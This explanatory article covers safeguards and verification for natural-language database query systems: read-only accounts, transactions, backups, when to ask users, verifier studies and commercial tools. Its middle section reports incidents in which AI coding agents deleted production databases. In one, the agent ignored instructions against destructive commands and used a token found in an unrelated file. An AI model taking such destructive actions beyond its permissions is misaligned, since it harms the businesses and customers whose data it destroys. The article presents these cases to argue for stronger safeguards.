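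Running extra queries can still cost money, because many cloud databases charge for computing time or for the data a query reads. A slow query can also hold up other users, and running extra queries can expose private data. Oracle's *Use AI Keyword to Enter Prompts* describes an option called `narrate` in Select AI, its tool for asking a database questions in plain language. The option sends the query's result to a language model to put into words. If the result contains salaries, the company that runs the model may receive them before the user has checked the query. A system can avoid this by displaying the results without sending them to the model.

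Commands that change or delete data need the check first. Suppose the manager writes, "Delete the 2025 orders." The ambiguity about the date now determines which records disappear:

| Command | Orders deleted | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| By order date | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| By ship date | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Year left out by mistake | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

### Limiting the damage

Since users miss some errors, a restatement shouldn't be the only protection. The simplest addition is a read-only account. The database checks every command against the account's permissions and refuses to delete anything, even if the user approved it. A system that only answers questions needs no other kind of account. Oracle's Select AI similarly can't run commands that change data or table structure. However, a read-only account doesn't prevent silent errors, such as a query for the wrong revenue, because those queries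 only read data.

If the system has to change data, it can first show the rows a command would affect. For a deletion, it runs a `SELECT` with the same conditions. A count of these rows is enough to reveal the missing year, because the manager would see four orders instead of three. But the count is three with either date, so the manager has to look at the orders themselves to tell those commands apart.

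A transaction lets the user inspect a change before it becomes permanent:

```sql
BEGIN;

DELETE FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-01-01';

SELECT * FROM orders;

ROLLBACK;
```

After `BEGIN`, the database treats the deletion as provisional. The `SELECT` shows what would be left, and `ROLLBACK` brings the deleted rows back. To keep the change, the system would send `COMMIT` instead, after which the deletion can't be rolled back. An open transaction can block other people who need the same rows, so the system can't wait long for an answer.

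The last resort is restoring a backup, which usually loses whatever people entered after it was made. A backup stored with the original can also be lost with it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it happened like this:

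1. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes.
4. The agent sent Railway a single command. Railway deleted the live database without asking for confirmation.

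The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, and the most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

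The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway. A token without permission to delete would have stopped it. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted this way. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits the setup process didn't make the difference clear. Users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to those deletions.

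The agent's command was not SQL, and a delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect the rows inside a database. Another Railway customer asked for similar help in a support thread called *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` is an SQL command that deletes a whole group of tables. A staff member replied that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards had covered the deletion of the volume.

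Previews and backups can also fail if nobody checks them. Two months earlier, Claude Code had deleted the database of an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev, who explains the mistake in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (also reported in Fortune, 2026). The agent was using Terraform, which can list planned changes to cloud systems before making them, but Grigorev had let the agent handle the plans as well as the changes. The automatic backups disappeared with the database, and Amazon took 24 hours to restore it from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands personally. Every night, a program restores the latest backup and runs a small query to check that it works.

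### When is a check worth the user's time?

A check is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs on average. Let *e* be the chance that the query is wrong, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss that the user avoids by catching an error. On the other side, *t* is the cost of the user's time, *f* is the share of correct queries that the user rejects, and *r* is the cost of each false rejection. The system should ask when

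*e* × *c* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *r*

Suppose that 10% of queries are wrong and that users catch 77% of them, the rate at which Berant and colleagues' workers chose None when it was correct. Reading the restatement takes $2 of the user's time, which is two minutes at $60 an hour. Users reject 20% of correct queries, and each false rejection costs $10 because they have to rephrase the question or ask a colleague. The cost of asking is then

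$2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 = $3.80

If an error would cost $500, the check saves 0.1 × 0.77 × $500 = $38.50 on average, so the system should ask. If an error would cost only $20, the check saves $1.54 on average, so the system should not ask. The average saving equals the cost of the check when an error would cost about $49.

This threshold rises quickly as the system gets better:

| Chance of error | Cost of asking | Ask if an error costs more than |
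|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.00 | $8 |
| 10% | $3.80 | $49 |
| 2% | $3.96 | $257 |

The loss needed to justify asking also rises if users pay less attention. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, asking at a 10% error rate would be worthwhile only for losses above about $280.

The system usually has no estimate of what a mistake would cost, but it can detect when the manager saves or schedules a query. An error that costs $20 each month costs $240 over a year. Checking the query once, when the manager saves it, would then save $18.48 on average, nearly five times the cost of the check. For a command that deletes data, the loss can be so large that asking is worthwhile even when an error is very unlikely. A reliable way to undo the command reduces that loss, so the system can ask less often, which makes users less likely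 to approve requests out of habit.

### Choosing which queries to show

The chance of error isn't the same for every query, so software can save users time by picking out the doubtful ones. Alrashed and colleagues tested three verifiers, programs that judge whether a query answers the question without seeing the correct query:

- In a direct critique, a language model reads the question, the SQL and a description of the database, and judges whether the query is correct.
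- In a round-trip critique, one model translates the SQL back into a question without seeing the original. Another model compares the two questions and scores the match from 1 to 5. The verifier flags the query if the score is below 4.
- In a synthetic test, a model invents a small database and works out what the answer to the question should be. The verifier runs the query on this database and flags it if the result is different.

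For example, the query that leaves out the year adds up every order. The round trip might turn it into "What is our total revenue?", which doesn't match the original question, "What was our revenue in 2025?" For the synthetic test, the model might generate a 2024 order for 70 and a 2025 order for 30, with 30 as the expected answer. The query returns 100, so the verifier flags it.

Reading A could pass both tests even if the manager meant reading D. "What was the total value of orders placed in 2025?" is a reasonable version of the original question, and a model that uses the order date will predict the same answer that the query returns. The tests are therefore better at catching mistranslations than ambiguity.

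Alrashed and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for all three verifiers. They tested them on reference queries from Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, together with queries written by a text-to-SQL system:

| Verifier | Wrong queries flagged | Correct queries flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% | 8 s |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% | 41 s |
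| Synthetic test | 40.5% | 16.9% | 51 s |
| Any of the three | 63.6% | 32.6% | not reported |

The direct critique, a common method in existing systems, missed more than three-quarters of the wrong queries. Combining the verifiers helps because they tend to miss different errors. The round-trip critique and the synthetic test both accepted the same wrong query 40.2% of the time, close to the 39% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

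However, the combination also flags nearly a third of correct queries. It is slow too, taking more than 90 seconds if the round trip and the synthetic test run one after the other. Running them at the same time should shorten the wait but would not reduce the number of model calls.

Alrashed and colleagues then had the system abstain, meaning that it gave no answer when any of the three verifiers flagged the query. The system answered 59.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those rose from 73.0% to 83.1%. For every 100 questions, that works out as follows:

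| | Query right | Query wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | 49 | 10 |
| System abstains | 24 | 17 |

Abstaining prevents 17 wrong answers but also withholds 24 right ones, so it helps only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Alrashed and colleagues use a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. Abstaining lowers this score from 0.459 to 0.392 when the penalty is one, but raises it from 0.189 to 0.292 when the penalty is two.

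Instead of abstaining, the system could ask the user about the flagged queries. About 42% of them are wrong, compared with 17% of the others. Under the earlier assumptions about users, and with a loss of $20 per error, the rule gives different answers for the two groups:

| Query | Average saving | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $6.47 | $3.16 | yes |
| Not flagged | $2.62 | $3.66 | no |

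This assumes that users catch the same share of errors in both groups, but the errors that the software misses may also be harder for people to see. Alrashed and colleagues examined a small sample by hand and found that the missed errors included conditions that were too loose, such as `OR` in place of `AND`.

For a list of candidates, a system could combine this kind of check with a search for ambiguity:

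1. It generates candidates, including different readings of the question, and runs the ones that only read data, with a limit on time and cost.
2. A verifier checks each candidate. The system puts flagged candidates lower on the list but doesn't delete them, because many are correct.
3. If the remaining candidates represent different readings and return different results, the system shows them to the user.
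4. If they agree, it applies the rule to decide whether to ask for confirmation or just show the answer with its restatement.
5. If the verifier has flagged every candidate, the system warns the user and offers the None option prominently.

Other verifiers could do the second step. *DPC* (2026) builds a small database on which the candidates return different results, and uses it to choose between them. *TraceSQL* (2026) learns from candidates that researchers have labelled by running them, and keeps the evidence for each judgment. A system could show the user that evidence to explain why it is asking. But a verifier trained on benchmark labels may also learn the mistakes in them.

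### When the answer key is wrong

Alrashed and colleagues noticed that their verifiers were often right to reject a benchmark's own reference query. One question asked for the acres burned in North Carolina, but the reference query looked up New York. Another asked how many cities are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counted rows instead of distinct cities, which gave the right number only because no city in that county appeared twice. For Loudoun County, the same query would return 36 instead of 16.

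The synthetic test rejected 1,067 reference queries. Alrashed and colleagues examined a random sample of 90:

| Verdict of the synthetic test | Reference queries | Examined | Benchmark at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the reference query, accepted the system's query | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| Rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |

The benchmark was at fault in 63 of the 90 cases, or 70%. The reference SQL was wrong in 42 of them, the question was ambiguous in 19, and the query returned extra columns in two. The verifier was wrong in 25 cases.

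They summarise this as over two-thirds of "generator failures" coming from flawed labels, which is somewhat too strong. The sample gives both groups equal weight, although the second is twice as large. Adjusting for this, Alrashed and colleagues estimate 674 faults among the 1,067, or 63%, with a 99% confidence interval from 359 to 910. The figure also covers only reference queries that the synthetic test had rejected, not all the questions a text-to-SQL system appears to get wrong.

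The faulty labels make the verifiers look worse than they are. After correcting for them, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that the synthetic test alone flags about 59% of wrong queries instead of 40.5%, and only about 4% of correct ones instead of 16.9%. If this estimate is right, a fair number of the 24 answers that were labelled correct but withheld by the abstaining system were actually wrong. But the correction depends on a small sample that the verifier's developers judged themselves.

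*SpotIt* (2025) found similar problems using a different method, formal verification, which searches for a database on which two queries return different results. It found wrong queries that ordinary tests had missed, but faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions explained a significant portion of the disagreements.

Flawed labels can also hide a system's mistakes. Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (2026), checked 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that contained errors and retested five systems. OpenSearch-SQL's score fell from 71% to 69%. On four questions, its query and the human annotators' query both failed to remove duplicates before counting, so the benchmark had marked the wrong query as right. A company that wants to know its error rate for the rule should therefore have someone check a sample of queries by hand, including some that match the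 expected result.

### What commercial tools show

Commercial tools generally run the query first and leave the checking to the user. Databricks, a data platform, says in *Use a Genie space to explore business data* that its assistant Genie usually returns a short summary, a table of results and the names of the source tables. The user has to click "Show code" to see the SQL and open another section to see how Genie interpreted the question. If Genie can't answer, it may ask for clarification, for example about what counts as a lost customer.

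The summary describes only the result, so a manager who read "Revenue in 2025 was 350" could not tell which date or refund rule Genie had used. Genie also displays the filters it applied and lets the user edit them, which is more helpful. The manager could see from a filter on `order_date` which date Genie had used, but could easily miss that there was no filter on `status`.

Genie labels an answer "Trusted" when it used a query or function that someone at the company had written for such questions. Databricks says that an author has verified the exact logic. This could settle the question of refunds for everybody. But Databricks also warns that Genie occasionally matches a question to the wrong trusted query, so verified SQL may still not answer the question the user asked.

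Oracle's Select AI lets the user choose what to see. The default action, `runsql`, runs the query immediately, according to Oracle's *Examples of Using Select AI*. Two other actions are available: `showsql` displays the SQL, and `explainsql` explains it in plain language. A user who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to use either.

Snowflake's assistant, Cortex Analyst, checks a question before answering it. It is meant to reject ambiguous questions and suggest alternatives. Snowflake's 2024 description gives the example "What was the best product last year?", which is ambiguous if a company has several ways to measure the best product. The system also rewrites follow-up questions in full. In an example from Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst*, "What about North America?" becomes "What is the month-over-month revenue growth for 2021 in North America?" This can prevent a misunderstanding,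 but Cortex Analyst rewrites the question before it generates the SQL, so the new wording can't reveal a mistake in the query.

Auto, the assistant from the software company Strategy, comes closer to offering a choice of interpretations. It makes suggestions that begin "Did you mean...?" and saves the user's responses for later questions. When it uses a saved response, an icon appears beside the answer, which the user can open to see the assumptions behind the answer. The user can also delete a saved response that no longer applies, such as a preference for leaving out refunds.

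Genie's users can also ask for human help with a "Request review" button, which sends the answer to the people responsible for that set of data to confirm or correct. These reviewers are more likely than the manager to know SQL and the company's definition of revenue. However, Genie has already shown the figure by then, and the manager has to suspect a problem before asking for a review.
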